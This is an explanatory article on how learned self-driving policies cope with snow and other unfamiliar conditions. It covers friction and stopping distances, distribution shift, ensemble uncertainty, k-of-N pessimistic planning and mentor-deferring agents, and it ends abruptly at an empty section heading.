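# How learned driving policies handle snow and other unfamiliar road conditions

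## Why snow makes a road both more dangerous and less familiar

A driving policy is the function that turns what a vehicle senses into steering, braking and speed. Engineers can write this function by hand or fit it to data, usually with a neural network. A policy fitted to data is called a learned driving policy. It can drive well on roads like those in its data, but it will eventually meet a novel condition, meaning a road surface, a kind of weather or a traffic situation that was absent from the data or very rare in it.

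In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021) describe a self-driving car that learned to drive through experience and encounters snow-covered roads for the first time. Snow makes the road more dangerous because tyres lose traction more easily, and less familiar because it changes how the road looks. A natural response would be to drive more slowly, but they argue that the learning algorithms of the time did not develop this intuition.

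The two problems compound for a policy with no snow in its training data. A person who recognises snow can allow for the lost grip, but the policy has learned nothing that links a white surface to a longer braking distance.

### Grip and stopping distance

The friction coefficient, μ, is the ratio of the greatest grip a tyre can get to the weight resting on it. A lower μ means a more slippery road, but μ depends on the tyre as well as the road. *Feasibility of Using Friction Indicators to Improve Winter Maintenance Operations and Mobility* (Al-Qadi, Loulizi and colleagues, 2002) lists tyre pressure, rubber and tread among the things that change it, along with pavement texture, the vehicle's load and speed, temperature, and any water, slush, snow or ice between the tyre and the road.

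Stopping distance follows from μ by a short formula:

stopping distance = v·t + v²/(2μg)

Here v is the speed in metres per second, t is the time between a hazard appearing and the brakes taking hold, and g is the acceleration of gravity, 9.81 m/s². The term v·t is the distance the car covers before it starts to brake, which grip does not affect. The braking distance, v²/(2μg), grows with the square of the speed and doubles when μ halves.

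Braking to a stop from 50 km/h takes about 14 m at a μ of 0.7, 49 m at 0.2 and 98 m at 0.1. At a μ of 0.2, the car is still doing about 42 km/h after 14 m. To stop within that distance, it would have to brake from about 27 km/h.

Visibility also limits how fast a car can go if it must be able to stop within the stretch of road its driver or sensors can see. Falling snow shortens that stretch, and snow on the ground increases the stopping distance. With a μ of 0.2 and a reaction time of one second, the car can travel at about 44 km/h when the visible stretch is 50 m, but only about 29 km/h when it is 25 m.

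| μ | Braking distance from 50 km/h | Speed that keeps braking distance at 14 m | Highest speed with a 50 m view and 1 s reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 14 m | 50 km/h | 73 km/h |
| 0.2 | 49 m | 27 km/h | 44 km/h |
| 0.1 | 98 m | 19 km/h | 32 km/h |

*Comparison of standardised roughness measurement methods and friction potential tests*, by Müller and Müller, reports data from 2,080 emergency stops on a route around Berlin, each hard enough to trigger the anti-lock brakes. The friction coefficient, μ, was between 0.66 and 1.05 on dry asphalt and between 0.5 and 1.05 across dry, moist and wet surfaces. Engineers have conventionally used 0.10 for ice, although *Tire/Ice Friction Values* (1996) reports large percentage differences between ice surfaces in three years of tests.

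It is harder to give a single friction coefficient (μ) for snow. Siltanen (2026), in *Improving Winter Braking Safety for Heavy Vehicles*, a paper from the tyre maker Nokian, describes braking tests on a Finnish airfield, where a sensor in a truck tyre measured a μ of about 0.11 on polished snow. A passenger car in the same test programme stopped from roughly 80 km/h in 110 m, which implies a μ of about 0.23. A 76-tonne truck and trailer needed 207 m. Siltanen also estimates that all-season tyres lengthen winter braking distances by 10 to 25 per cent compared with winter tyres, and energy-efficient tyres by 25 to 50 per cent. Nokian has a commercial interest in that comparison, but it is plausible that winter tyres stop a vehicle sooner, which means that even cars on the same snowy street can have different safe speeds.

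A downhill slope also lengthens braking distance, and far more when grip is low. Trafitec's *Braking distance, friction and behaviour* (2024) sets out the Danish road standards, which add the road's gradient to μ in the braking-distance formula, so a downhill gradient of 5 per cent subtracts 0.05. At a μ of 0.7, that adds about a metre to the braking distance from 50 km/h. At a μ of 0.1, it doubles the distance to nearly 200 m. A policy that has driven down a hill only in summer may therefore have no experience of how much the slope affects braking when the road is slippery.

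### How a policy learns, and what snow changes

Most learned driving policies are trained by imitation learning, reinforcement learning, or a mixture of the two. Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce recorded expert driving. Each moment of the recording pairs the sensor readings with what the human driver did, and training adjusts the network until its outputs match the driver's actions. Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error, commonly in a simulator, using a numerical reward that might add points for progress and subtract them for a collision. Training shifts the policy towards whatever actions earned points.

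A driving policy trained by imitation slows down where the recorded drivers slowed down, and one trained by reinforcement learning slows down where speed reduced its reward in training. Neither method teaches a general idea of danger, so a policy trained only on clear roads has not been trained to slow down for snow.

This gap between the situations a policy was trained on and those it now encounters is called distribution shift. In snow, the shift has two parts that are useful to consider separately.

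One part of the problem is appearance shift, a change in what the sensors deliver. Snow hides lane markings and kerbs. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, can pick up flakes in the air as well as the objects behind them. *What's in the forecast* (2022), a post by the American robotaxi company Waymo, lists other problems for sensors: reflections from wet roads, data altered by fog, mist and rain, and droplets, dirt and ice that foul the sensors. Using several types of sensor helps because they do not all fail together. Waymo, for example, relies on radar and lidar when the weather impairs the cameras' view.

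The other part is response shift, a change in what the car does when the policy issues a command. On a level road, a car's maximum deceleration is the friction coefficient μ times g, which is 6.9 m/s² on a dry road (μ = 0.7), 2.0 m/s² on snow (μ = 0.2) and 1.0 m/s² on ice (μ = 0.1). If the policy commands 3 m/s², a firm but ordinary stop, the car slows at that rate on the dry road but at no more than 2 m/s² on snow and 1 m/s² on ice.

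Snow also changes how a vehicle should brake. A braking wheel turns a little more slowly than the road passes beneath it. Engineers call this difference slip and express it as a percentage of the vehicle's speed. In measurements collected by Al-Qadi and colleagues, grip peaked at about 18 per cent slip on dry surfaces, 20 per cent on wet ones and near 30 per cent on winter surfaces, though they caution that the peak is less well defined on snow and ice. An anti-lock braking system releases the brake at a set level of slip, then reapplies it, so a system set for dry asphalt may release the brake too early on snow.

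How a road looks and how a car responds on it can change independently. A ploughed and salted road between high snowbanks may look strange but still give good grip, whereas black ice gives hardly any grip even though it looks like wet tarmac. Better cameras, or training on pictures of winter streets, can make the ploughed road less strange, but they don't help with black ice.

A car also can't detect response shift while it drives gently. A request for 1 m/s² produces the same deceleration at a μ of 0.2 as at 0.7, and the difference appears only when the car requests more deceleration than the available grip allows. Müller and Müller therefore needed full emergency stops to measure that grip, which is one reason such data are hard to collect from everyday traffic. In *A Method for Obtaining Reference Friction Values*, Hjort, Bruzelius and Kharrazi write that training data on available friction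 in natural conditions are sparse, and that this limits methods that try to learn friction from data.

### Why a network answers on inputs unlike its data

A neural network produces an output even on a road unlike any in its training data, so the car cannot rely on a missing output as a warning. The network applies a fixed sequence of arithmetic, multiplying the input numbers by learned weights, adding the results, passing them through simple functions and repeating this layer by layer. It turns any camera image of the right size into a steering angle and a speed, and no step compares the image with the training set. If the network also outputs probabilities, a standard final step makes them add up to one whatever the image contains, so a high probability does not prove that the image is familiar.

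When snow makes a road unfamiliar, a learned driving policy has to extrapolate, and its training data do not determine how. Mohammedalamen and colleagues make this point about reward models, the learned functions that predict how good an outcome will be. Typically, several such models match everything in the familiar situations but still differ in novel ones.

The same holds for braking. In one model of a car, deceleration always equals what the policy requests, while in another it equals the request only up to a limit that depends on the surface. The two models make identical predictions for moderate braking on dry roads, so more data of that kind can't show which is right. On ice, the first predicts a normal stop and the second a long slide. Training that produces a single model gives one of these predictions, with no indication that the other model fit the data equally well.

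This is a case of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge and can be reduced with more data. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the world itself, so more data does not remove it. Mohammedalamen and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a die. Not knowing which number a throw will show is aleatoric uncertainty, while not knowing whether the die is fair is epistemic, because enough throws would settle it. On a winter road, uncertainty about the grip of the surface ahead is mostly epistemic, since braking hard would reveal much of it. Whether a pedestrian will step out from between two parked cars is partly a matter of chance, even for a driver who knows the street well.

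The distinction matters in practice because a system can account for random variation and still fail to account for what it hasn't learned. A planner that has learned exactly how much stopping distances on dry roads vary from one stop to the next will leave a margin for that variation. On ice, that margin will be far too small because the whole range of stopping distances shifts upward.

To estimate epistemic uncertainty, engineers often train several networks, called an ensemble, separately on the same task. Each network starts from different random weights and is trained on the examples in a different order. The networks tend to make similar predictions where data are plentiful, but their predictions can diverge where data run out, so engineers use the size of the difference as an estimate of the uncertainty. This estimate is imperfect because the networks share the same data and usually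 the same design. They may all learn the simpler braking model and predict a normal stop on ice.

### How people drive in snow

Human drivers are the natural comparison. About 12 per cent of US crashes happened in bad weather, according to the 2019 to 2023 averages in *How Do Weather Events Affect Roads?* from the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA). Most of these crashes happened in rain, and 18 per cent of them in freezing precipitation such as snow and sleet. The count covers only the weather at the moment of the crash, so it leaves out a car that slides off an icy road under a clear sky. FHWA's *Collaboration Across the Road Weather Enterprise* uses an older, broader definition that also includes crashes on slick pavement, and it puts the share at 22 per cent of all crashes.

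Such shares are a poor measure of risk, since they depend on how often it snows and how many people go out. Two studies give a better measure by comparing winter weather with dry or clear conditions. *Effects of winter precipitation on automobile collisions, injuries, and fatalities* (Black and Mote, 2015) matched periods of winter precipitation with dry periods in 13 US cities and found 19 per cent more crashes and 13 per cent more injuries during the precipitation. A study by Khattak and colleagues, cited in *Risk of death in crashes on Ontario's highways*, found 5.86 crashes per million vehicle-kilometres on American Interstates during snowstorms, about 14 times the rate of 0.41 in clear conditions. The increases differ so much partly because the first study covers winter precipitation of every intensity in cities, while the second covers storms on fast roads and divides by distance driven,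 which matters when many people stay at home.

According to FHWA, speeds fall by 30 to 40 per cent on snowy or slushy arterial roads (the main through-streets of a town). On freeways, they fall by 3 to 13 per cent in light rain or snow and by 5 to 40 per cent in heavy snow. Some of this is due to congestion rather than drivers choosing to slow down. Whether the lower speed is enough depends on how much grip remains. Braking distance is proportional to v²/μ, so a driver who slows by 30 per cent keeps the dry-road braking distance only if μ stays above about 0.34, and one who slows by 40 per cent only if it stays above about 0.25. At a μ of 0.2, a driver who slows from 50 km/h to between 30 and 35 km/h needs 18 to 24 m to brake, compared with 14 m at 50 km/h on a dry road.

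So people typically slow down a good deal, though less than the loss of grip on hard snow would call for. This should lead to more crashes at lower speeds, and the accident statistics fit. Eisenberg and Warner (2005), in *Effects of snowfalls on motor vehicle collisions, injuries, and fatalities*, linked daily weather records to 1.4 million fatal US crashes between 1975 and 2000 and to about 36 million less serious crashes in 17 states during the 1990s. Snow days had 7 per cent fewer fatal crashes than dry days, but 23 per cent more crashes with non-fatal injuries and 45 per cent more with only property damage. In HealthDay's *First Snowfall Most Perilous for Drivers*, Eisenberg explained that people drive much more slowly in snow, so crashes do less harm, and that fewer people are on the road.

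The first snowy day of the year was 14 per cent more dangerous than other snow days in terms of fatalities, and 34 per cent more dangerous for elderly drivers. Snow days usually have fewer deaths than dry days, but multiplying the ratios puts the first one slightly above a dry day. Part of the reason is probably a human version of distribution shift, in which the snow is much the same but drivers are out of practice. Eisenberg also suggested that people take a couple of snowfalls to start driving less, and the study did not count the cars on the road. The 14 per cent therefore doesn't separate the effect of unfamiliarity from that of traffic volume.

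*Friction measurement methods and correlation between road friction and traffic safety* lists the appearance of the road, the weather, the sound of the tyres and the sliding of the vehicle as the cues drivers respond to. The list does not include grip itself, which people seem to estimate badly. Zein (2009), in *Winter Maintenance Performance Measurement Using Friction Testing*, reports a Swedish experiment that found drivers very poor at evaluating different friction conditions. Human caution in snow is therefore fairly crude. Drivers react to whiteness and to the feel of a skid, and this works as well as it does because lower speed helps even a driver who has misjudged the road.

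### Five places caution can come from

Driving more slowly is not always safer, so appropriate caution here means giving up speed or progress in proportion to the real danger, without creating a new danger such as stopping in traffic. A car fails this standard if it crawls along a dry, well-gritted road because the verges are white, or if it takes an icy bend at the summer speed limit. Completing a snowy test route does not prove that a car was appropriately cautious, because it may have driven at full speed and succeeded only because nothing stepped in front of it.

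If an automated car slows down in snow, that behaviour could have any of several sources, and a roadside observer could not tell which.

The simplest approach is a condition-specific rule, written in advance for one named condition, such as "drive no faster than 40 km/h in snow." Anyone can read and check such a rule, but it needs a reliable way to detect the condition. Friction also varies so much within "snow" that any single speed cap will be too slow on some days and too fast on others. And these rules cover only the conditions somebody thought of, so rules for snow, ice and floodwater don't cover spilled grain or a burst oil drum. Mohammedalamen and colleagues object to safety information written in advance for this reason, arguing that listing every potentially hazardous situation is generally infeasible in a realistic application.

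Under a general rule, the car slows down whenever it is unsure, rather than only in listed conditions. It might reduce speed whenever disagreement among an ensemble of models passes some threshold, whether the cause is snow or spilled grain. The data determine when the car counts as unsure, but the engineer still decides how it responds. Slowing down is a good response to most unfamiliar scenes but a bad one to a few, such as a level crossing or a motorway lane with a lorry close behind. The rule also has no effect when the models agree on a wrong answer.

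Pessimistic planning also leaves the choice of response to the system. The planner keeps several learned models that all fit its experience and chooses the action that does best under the least favourable model it considers plausible. With the two braking models described above, it would plan for the long slide and approach the junction slowly, without having been told that slowness is safe or that ice exists. Of the five sources, this comes nearest to a car working out caution for itself, but it works only if the models include the bad possibility. Mohammedalamen and colleagues warn against equating caution with robustness to epistemic uncertainty, because whether a robust policy behaves cautiously depends critically on its initial beliefs. They also tested their method only with uncertainty about rewards, and left for later work uncertainty about how the world responds to actions, which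 is the kind a slippery road creates.

A simple way to make a policy slow down in snow is to train it on recordings of people who did. This can work well, and it may be the most natural way to learn the conventions of winter traffic, such as how much room other drivers leave. But snow is then no longer new to the policy, so its good behaviour there is weak evidence of how it will handle other conditions missing from the data. The policy also copies people's misjudgements of grip. And if people slowed down because they heard the tyres or felt the car slide, a policy trained only on camera images has to learn to slow down without those cues.

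The last source lies outside the vehicle's driving software. Every automated driving service has an operational design domain, the places, weather and road types in which the system is permitted or designed to drive. An operator can exclude snow from that domain and keep the fleet parked when it snows. In a post on weather and safety, Waymo accepts that no driver, human or machine, should drive in some conditions. The company also uses its weather research to define where and when its vehicles operate, and it designs them to detect a storm that arrives mid-journey and stop safely until conditions improve.

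Keeping the cars parked may well be the most appropriate form of caution on a bad enough day. But the operator makes that decision, so if a fleet has a spotless winter record because its cars stayed parked, the record isn't evidence that its driving policy is cautious.

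## The formal argument that uncertainty can produce caution

Pessimistic planning needs a measure of the planner's uncertainty and an objective that penalizes actions for that uncertainty. Ordinary reinforcement learning with one learned model has neither.

### Why one learned model gives no caution

The usual mathematical setting is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of the states the car can be in, the actions open to it, the probability that an action leads from one state to another (the dynamics), and a reward for each step. Mohammedalamen and colleagues write the value of a policy π under a reward function r as

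v(π; r) = (1 − γ) · E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and E is the average over chance events. The discount factor γ, a number below one, gives later rewards less weight, and multiplying by 1 − γ keeps the result on the same scale as a single reward.

They then split the world into a familiar MDP, where the car trained and collected rewards, and a novel one, where it gets no feedback. In the 2025 revision, Mohammedalamen and colleagues make explicit that the policy does not adapt after training, so it has to be careful the first time. A car with a single learned reward model extrapolates to the novel MDP by predicting rewards for snowy states and picking the policy with the highest predicted value.

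This calculation ignores how uncertain the predictions are. A predicted reward of 3 for driving fast on snow counts as much as a reward of 3 that the car has collected a thousand times on dry asphalt. Choosing the action with the highest predicted reward also favours actions that the model has overrated. Mohammedalamen and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between ten actions with uncertain rewards and an eleventh that always gives a small reward. If the model overestimates just one of the ten by enough, the planner will choose it over the certain reward. A car choosing among many speeds and paths has the same problem.

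Planners that guard against aleatoric uncertainty have the same problem. They use a single model to predict a range of outcomes and give extra weight to the bad ones, but a safety margin learned on dry roads is still too small for ice. If the model predicts no randomness, the planner has no range of outcomes to guard against and behaves like an ordinary planner that extrapolates from its training data.

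### Worst case, conditional value at risk and k-of-N

The alternative starts from several models that fit the familiar data about equally well. Suppose a car with three such reward models, A, B and C, reaches its first snowy street and has three options. Each model gives each option a total score.

| Option | A | B | C | Average | Mean of two worst | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 3 | 3 | −2 | 1.33 | 0.5 | −2 |
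| Slow | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Models A and B reward speed on snow as they do on dry roads, while C predicts that driving fast will end badly. A planner that averages the three models' scores chooses to drive fast. Averaging takes some account of danger, since the planner would switch to driving slowly if C's score for driving fast fell below −3.5. But when only a few models predict a hazard, their predictions must be extreme to change the average much.

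A worst-case planner rates each policy by the lowest value that any model in the set gives it, then picks the policy with the highest rating. Here it picks slow, because slow's lowest value is 0.5, while the other policies' lowest values are 0 and −2. The objective ignores how probable each model is, so a single improbable model can determine which policy is picked. Chen and Bowling, in *Tractable Objectives for Robust Policy Optimization*, note that critics have found it overly conservative for this reason. They add that it makes no sense when beliefs spread over an unbounded range of models, because there is always a worse one.

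Percentile objectives are less extreme. At the 10 per cent level, the planner rates a policy by the score it reaches or beats under 90 per cent of the models, a quantity known in finance as value at risk. This ignores how badly the policy does under the remaining tenth. Finding the best policy is also NP-hard in general, so no known method stays fast as the problem grows. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average score under the worst tenth of the models, so it reflects how bad those cases are, and it is easier to optimise.

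The k-of-N measure, which Chen and Bowling introduced, is a close relative of CVaR that needs only the ability to draw models at random from the planner's beliefs. To rate a policy, the planner:

1. draws N models;
2. works out the policy's value under each and ranks the models by it;
3. averages the value over the k models where the policy does worst.

The rating is the average result of this procedure over many draws. When k equals N, the rating is the plain average. When k is 1, it approaches the worst case as N grows. When N grows with k/N held fixed, it approaches CVaR at level k/N. If the planner in the example uses all three models each time and sets k to 2, it gets the "mean of two worst" column and picks slow.

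Settings of 1-of-5 and 10-of-50 have the same ratio and both target the worst fifth of the models, but 1-of-5 puts about 67 per cent of its weight there and 10-of-50 about 89 per cent. In a simulated insulin-dosing task, Chen and Bowling found that the two settings produced quite different policies. The 10-of-50 policy did worse in favourable cases and slightly better in the worst fifth.

N also determines how rare a prediction of disaster can be within the ensemble and still matter. If one model in a hundred predicts disaster on snow, a draw of 20 models includes at least one that does about 18 per cent of the time. 1-of-20 therefore gives the predicted disaster about 18 per cent of the weight, while a plain average would give it 1 per cent.

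### How the example can go wrong

All the caution in the example comes from model C. If C also scored fast at 3, every objective in the table would select fast, whatever the values of k and N, because the models would no longer disagree.

If we restore the original table and lower only C's score for slow, from 0.5 to −0.5, the worst-case planner stops, since 0 beats −0.5 and −2. The planner that averages the two worst scores speeds up, because slow now rates 0.25 and fast still rates 0.5. It does so even though the only change was that driving slowly began to look more dangerous. Ranking options pessimistically therefore doesn't reliably favour the slower one.

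Stopping is safe only if the models correctly predict that it carries no penalty. If a lorry is close behind, the true score for stopping might be −5, and the worst-case planner would have chosen the most dangerous option on the list.

There is some reason to expect an ensemble to make this mistake. Mohammedalamen and colleagues explain how their networks come to agree on a safe fallback. When an action earns the same reward throughout training, a penalty on large weights pushes the final-layer weights for that action towards zero, leaving only a constant. Every network then predicts that constant in every state, including novel ones. This prediction is correct in their example, where the eleventh action always earns the same reward. But if a car always scored zero for standing still in training, its networks could all wrongly predict zero for standing still in the middle lane of a motorway.

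### Computing a k-of-N policy

Rating three options by hand is easy, but a driving policy has to specify an action for every state, and the k worst models change as the policy changes. Chen and Bowling therefore treat the problem as a game. Chance draws N models, an adversary keeps the k that are worst for the planner's policy, and chance picks one of those k. The planner has to act without knowing which one. A policy that does best against this adversary is also best under the k-of-N measure.

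Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), an algorithm for large games with hidden information, finds such a policy by repeated small corrections. In the version that Mohammedalamen and colleagues use, each round goes as follows:

1. Draw N reward models from the ensemble.
2. Evaluate the current policy under each, and average the k worst into a single reward function.
3. In every state, compute each action's regret, meaning how much more the car would have scored by taking that action than by following its current policy.
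4. Add these regrets to a running total, and choose each action from now on with a probability proportional to its total, counting negative totals as zero.

The original table illustrates the method when every round includes all three models and k is 1. A starting policy that picks each option a third of the time scores 1.33 under A and B and −0.5 under C, so C is the worst model. Under C, fast would have scored 1.5 less than this policy, slow 1 more and stop 0.5 more. The next policy therefore picks slow two-thirds of the time and stop one-third. After the second round, the policy picks slow seven-eighths of the time, and after the third it always picks slow.

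Chen and Bowling's method covered tasks that end after a fixed number of steps. The convergence theorem that Mohammedalamen and colleagues proved in 2021 extends it to tasks without an end, which is the natural way to describe driving. After T rounds, with probability at least 1 − p, the best policy so far is within ε of the best achievable k-of-N value, where

ε = C/((1 − γ)T) + 4U · √(2 log(1/p)/T)

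U is the largest absolute value a reward can have. C bounds the total regret that can build up in any one state. For the update rule above, C is 2U√(|A|T), where |A| is the number of actions. Both terms shrink in proportion to 1/√T, so halving the error takes four times as many rounds.

The guarantee is very loose at realistic settings. With five actions and a γ of 0.99, the first term after 100 rounds is about 45U, although the values of two policies can never differ by more than 2U. Reducing that term to 0.1U would take 20 million rounds. Mohammedalamen and colleagues ran 100 rounds at these settings in a miniature driving task, and the more pessimistic policies drove more slowly. The researchers also used the last policy from each run, whereas the theorem covers the best one or, with a weaker bound, one picked at random. They argue that 100 rounds were enough because the scores levelled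 off early. This argument is reasonable but relies little on the theorem.

The proof also requires a finite number of states and actions, bounded rewards, known and fixed dynamics, and an exact value for every policy under every sampled reward function. The algorithm keeps a separate entry for each state, so it can't run directly on camera images, though Mohammedalamen and colleagues point to versions of CFR that use neural networks instead.

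Even if all those conditions held, the theorem would still concern only the best policy for a given set of beliefs, whatever those beliefs are. If every model in the ensemble rewards driving fast on snow, the algorithm converges just as reliably to a policy that drives fast.

### Agents that hand over to a mentor

Other theoretical work does not assume known dynamics and examines what an agent could guarantee with unlimited computing power. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) defines an agent that considers a countable set of world-models. Each model predicts the next observation and reward from the entire history and the next action, so the agent can be unsure about the road's grip.

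The agent updates the probability of each world-model as it gains experience. It keeps the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, and follows the policy with the best worst-case result across those models. At a β of 0.95, it can ignore unlikely models with a combined probability of nearly 5 per cent. Some cut-off seems necessary, because extreme pessimism did more harm than good in experiments by Gaskett (2003), which Cohen and Hutter cite.

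A pessimistic agent has little reason to explore, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, either a human or a policy already known to be safe, who can choose the next action on request. At every step, the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor from its beliefs and uses them to estimate how well the mentor would do. It defers to the mentor if that estimate exceeds its own worst-case value by a randomly drawn margin, or if its worst-case value is zero.

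The paper proves that the agent's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's and that the probability that the agent defers to the mentor falls to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. In one toy case, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth 0.5, and the agent eventually takes the better action more than half the time.

The safety result concerns events that have never happened. For such an event, E, a world-model could match the true world until E occurs and then give zero reward forever. No experience so far can count against this model, because it has made the same predictions as the true world-model at every step. If β is high enough to keep it in the set, any action that causes E has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or defers to the mentor. The designers don't need to describe E in advance,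 as long as a program within certain limits of time and memory could detect it.

The probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time is at most (1 − β)/w, where w is the initial probability of the imagined model. If w is one in a million, keeping the risk below 1 per cent requires a β of at least 0.99999999. An agent that pessimistic has to plan around many far-fetched models, which could make it very reluctant to act without its mentor early on.

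For a car, the event E might be driving above 30 km/h on a snow-covered road. The agent would very probably let the mentor do this first. Once the mentor has done it, the event has a precedent and the guarantee no longer applies. How the agent drives on the next snowy day then depends on what it learned from watching the mentor.

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, get a similar effect by changing only the range of rewards the agent considers possible. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's beliefs also allow for a reward of −L, a large loss that it never experiences. After a long run of good rewards, the agent believes that trying something new could gain it little and lose it a great deal. It maximises expected reward under its combined beliefs, with no worst-case step, and hands control to a mentor whenever the value it predicts falls to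 −1 or lower.

Even a small probability of disaster is enough to make the agent hand over. If it assigns probability q to a permanent reward of −L, its predicted value is at most 1 − (L + 1)q, which falls to −1 when q is 2/(L + 1). The agent hands over at a 2 per cent chance of disaster when L is 99, and at 0.2 per cent when L is 999. Maximizing expected reward can therefore produce caution, provided the agent's beliefs include a bad enough outcome.

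The agent also hands control to a mentor at random to learn. The probability of this falls from 10 per cent at step 1,000 to 1 per cent at step 1,000,000. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that, over T steps, the number of steps on which the agent does noticeably worse than its best mentor grows at a rate close to T^(2/3), so the share of such steps approaches zero. Cohen and Hutter did not prove a comparable rate.

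The safety result applies to any event that a program of K bits can recognise from the agent's history. The agent's own policy never triggers such an event before a mentor does, provided L is at least 2^(K + c) for some fixed constant c. Each extra bit doubles the L required, so guarding against simpler kinds of novelty takes a smaller L. A program that checks whether the thermometer has dropped below zero is much shorter than one that recognises slush from raw camera data.

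These guarantees are hard to achieve in practice. Cohen and Hutter's agent is tractable only with very simple sets of models, and their proofs assume that the true world and the true mentor are among the models considered. The Golden Handcuffs agent is not computable, and Ebtekar and Cohen leave experiments to future work. They acknowledge that the agent does not distinguish good novelty from bad, so a car built this way might hand over control for a newly painted bus lane as readily as for snow. They also rely on the mentors never causing the catastrophe themselves.

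The mentor also takes control immediately in both designs, whereas a human driver needs time to take over, and a car at 50 km/h travels 14 m every second. If the driver does take over when snow starts to fall and drives home slowly, the caution comes from the driver. The agent has only recognised that the situation is new, which is useful but a smaller achievement than working out how to drive in it.

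### Why ice is harder than the theory allows

The 2021 theorem covers uncertain rewards with known dynamics, but ice mainly makes the dynamics uncertain. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h when a pedestrian steps out 30 m ahead, and every reward model heavily penalizes hitting a pedestrian. A planner with dry-road dynamics predicts that the car will stop in 14 m, so every reward model scores its speed as acceptable. At a friction coefficient of 0.2, the car needs 49 m. Using the worst of the reward models' scores makes no difference here, because they all score the same wrong prediction that the car will stop in time.

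Uncertain rewards can still slow the car if the white surface makes the models disagree. The car is then reacting to a change in appearance, which may be enough for much of a first snowfall but not for black ice. Mohammedalamen and colleagues describe known dynamics as a strong assumption that most practical applications would have to relax, and their 2025 revision does not solve the problem.

Chen and Bowling explain why planning is difficult when the dynamics are uncertain. If only the rewards are uncertain and the agent doesn't observe them while acting, it learns nothing useful from its past states and actions, so a good policy can depend on the current state and time step alone. With uncertain dynamics, the agent can learn from its past. For example, a driver who taps the brakes on an empty stretch learns something about the next bend. The best policy has to take this information into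 account, so it needs an instruction for every possible history.

The number of histories grows exponentially with the number of steps. Chen and Bowling's insulin task has nine states, three actions and three steps, which gives 27 decision points if only the rewards are uncertain and 6,813 if the dynamics are uncertain too. With ten steps, the figures would be 90 and about 71 trillion. A driving planner that decides ten times a second takes ten steps in one second.

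One way around this is to assume that the dynamics are drawn afresh each time the car returns to a state. Chen and Bowling note that a policy without memory is then sufficient again. But the car would treat every patch of road as an independent draw and learn nothing from its first skid, so the assumption fits poorly with a street that is icy from end to end.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (Mankowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2019) applies a worst-case objective to disturbed dynamics. It adds this objective to an existing reinforcement learning algorithm for continuous control, the kind of problem that steering and braking present. This addresses the right kind of uncertainty for ice, but the planner can only plan for the worst of the dynamics it covers, so these must include low grip. If an engineer adds low grip, the resulting caution comes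 partly from the engineer. Robust imitative planning, which researchers have tried in driving simulators, instead applies the worst-case objective to an ensemble trained on expert driving.

The two agents with mentors allow for uncertain dynamics, but black ice is a problem for them too. Their safety guarantees cover events that a program could recognise from the agent's history. If ice gives the same sensor readings as a wet road until the car begins to slide, the agent can't distinguish the two before then, and it has plenty of precedent for driving on wet roads at full speed.

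## Experiments in small artificial environments

Pessimistic planning produces caution only if the planner's models disagree about dangerous actions and agree about safe ones. No theorem guarantees that ordinary training will produce such models, so researchers have to test this. Mohammedalamen and colleagues ran four experiments with handwritten digits and one in a miniature driving world. In each, they trained networks to predict rewards in a familiar task. They then tested k-of-N planners, which plan for the k worst of N randomly drawn networks, in situations for which the training data contained no rewards.

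### Asking for help with an unfamiliar image

The familiar task uses the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The agent sees an image and picks one of eleven actions. Ten name a digit and earn +1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The eleventh, which the researchers call asking for help, earns +0.25 whatever the image shows. The agent receives only the actions' numbers, with no label marking the eleventh as safe.

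The test used 10,000 pictures of clothing and 20,800 of letters. An ordinary planner, which relies on a single network, asked for help with under 2 per cent of the clothing pictures. The pessimistic planners asked for help more often, but how much more depended on whether they computed one policy for all the pictures or a separate policy for each.

| Images | Ordinary planner | 1-of-20, all images together | 1-of-20, one image at a time |
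|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | under 2% | 29% | 89% |
| Letters | about 1% | 6% | 68% |
| Familiar digits | almost never | almost never | 2% |

The gap between 29 and 89 per cent comes from how the planner ranks its networks. When it plans for all the images together, it looks for the network that gives its policy the lowest average score across thousands of them. That network may still predict a high reward for labelling a particular boot a seven. When the planner handles the boot alone, it finds the network that predicts the lowest reward for that boot. A driving planner that ranks its models over a whole journey could have the same weakness, because a model that predicts disaster at one icy bend may not give one of the lowest scores for the whole journey.

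When the most pessimistic planner named a digit for a letter, the letter usually looked like a digit, such as o, s, i, l or z, which seems reasonable. But clothing has no correct digit, so the experiment can only show whether the agent falls back on the safe action, not how well it judges the danger.

The result depends on the networks making similar predictions for the help action. Something in training other than a penalty on large weights must have produced this similarity. Such a penalty would explain it, but the image experiments set the penalty to zero. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) describe a likely cause in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. Across eight datasets, they found that a network's output tends to drift towards a constant as its input becomes less like the training data. The constant is roughly the best prediction the network could make without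 using the input. This is 0.25 for the help action and about 0.1 for each digit, since each digit is correct about a tenth of the time.

If the drift were complete, every network would score asking for help above naming any digit, and a single network would be enough. The ordinary planner almost never asked for help, so the drift on clothing pictures must have been far from complete. Kang and colleagues made partial drift sufficient by setting the reward at +1 for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, the predicted reward for any answer drifts toward −3.5, well below the 0 for abstaining. They report good results from this simple approach, but also exceptions to the drift, including images altered to mislead the network.

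In a car, the same drift could reduce caution. If normal speed earned the highest average reward on clear roads, a network that falls back on averages would also favour it on snow. An engineer could choose rewards that make a slow speed the fallback, but would then be deciding in advance what counts as caution.

### When no action is always safe

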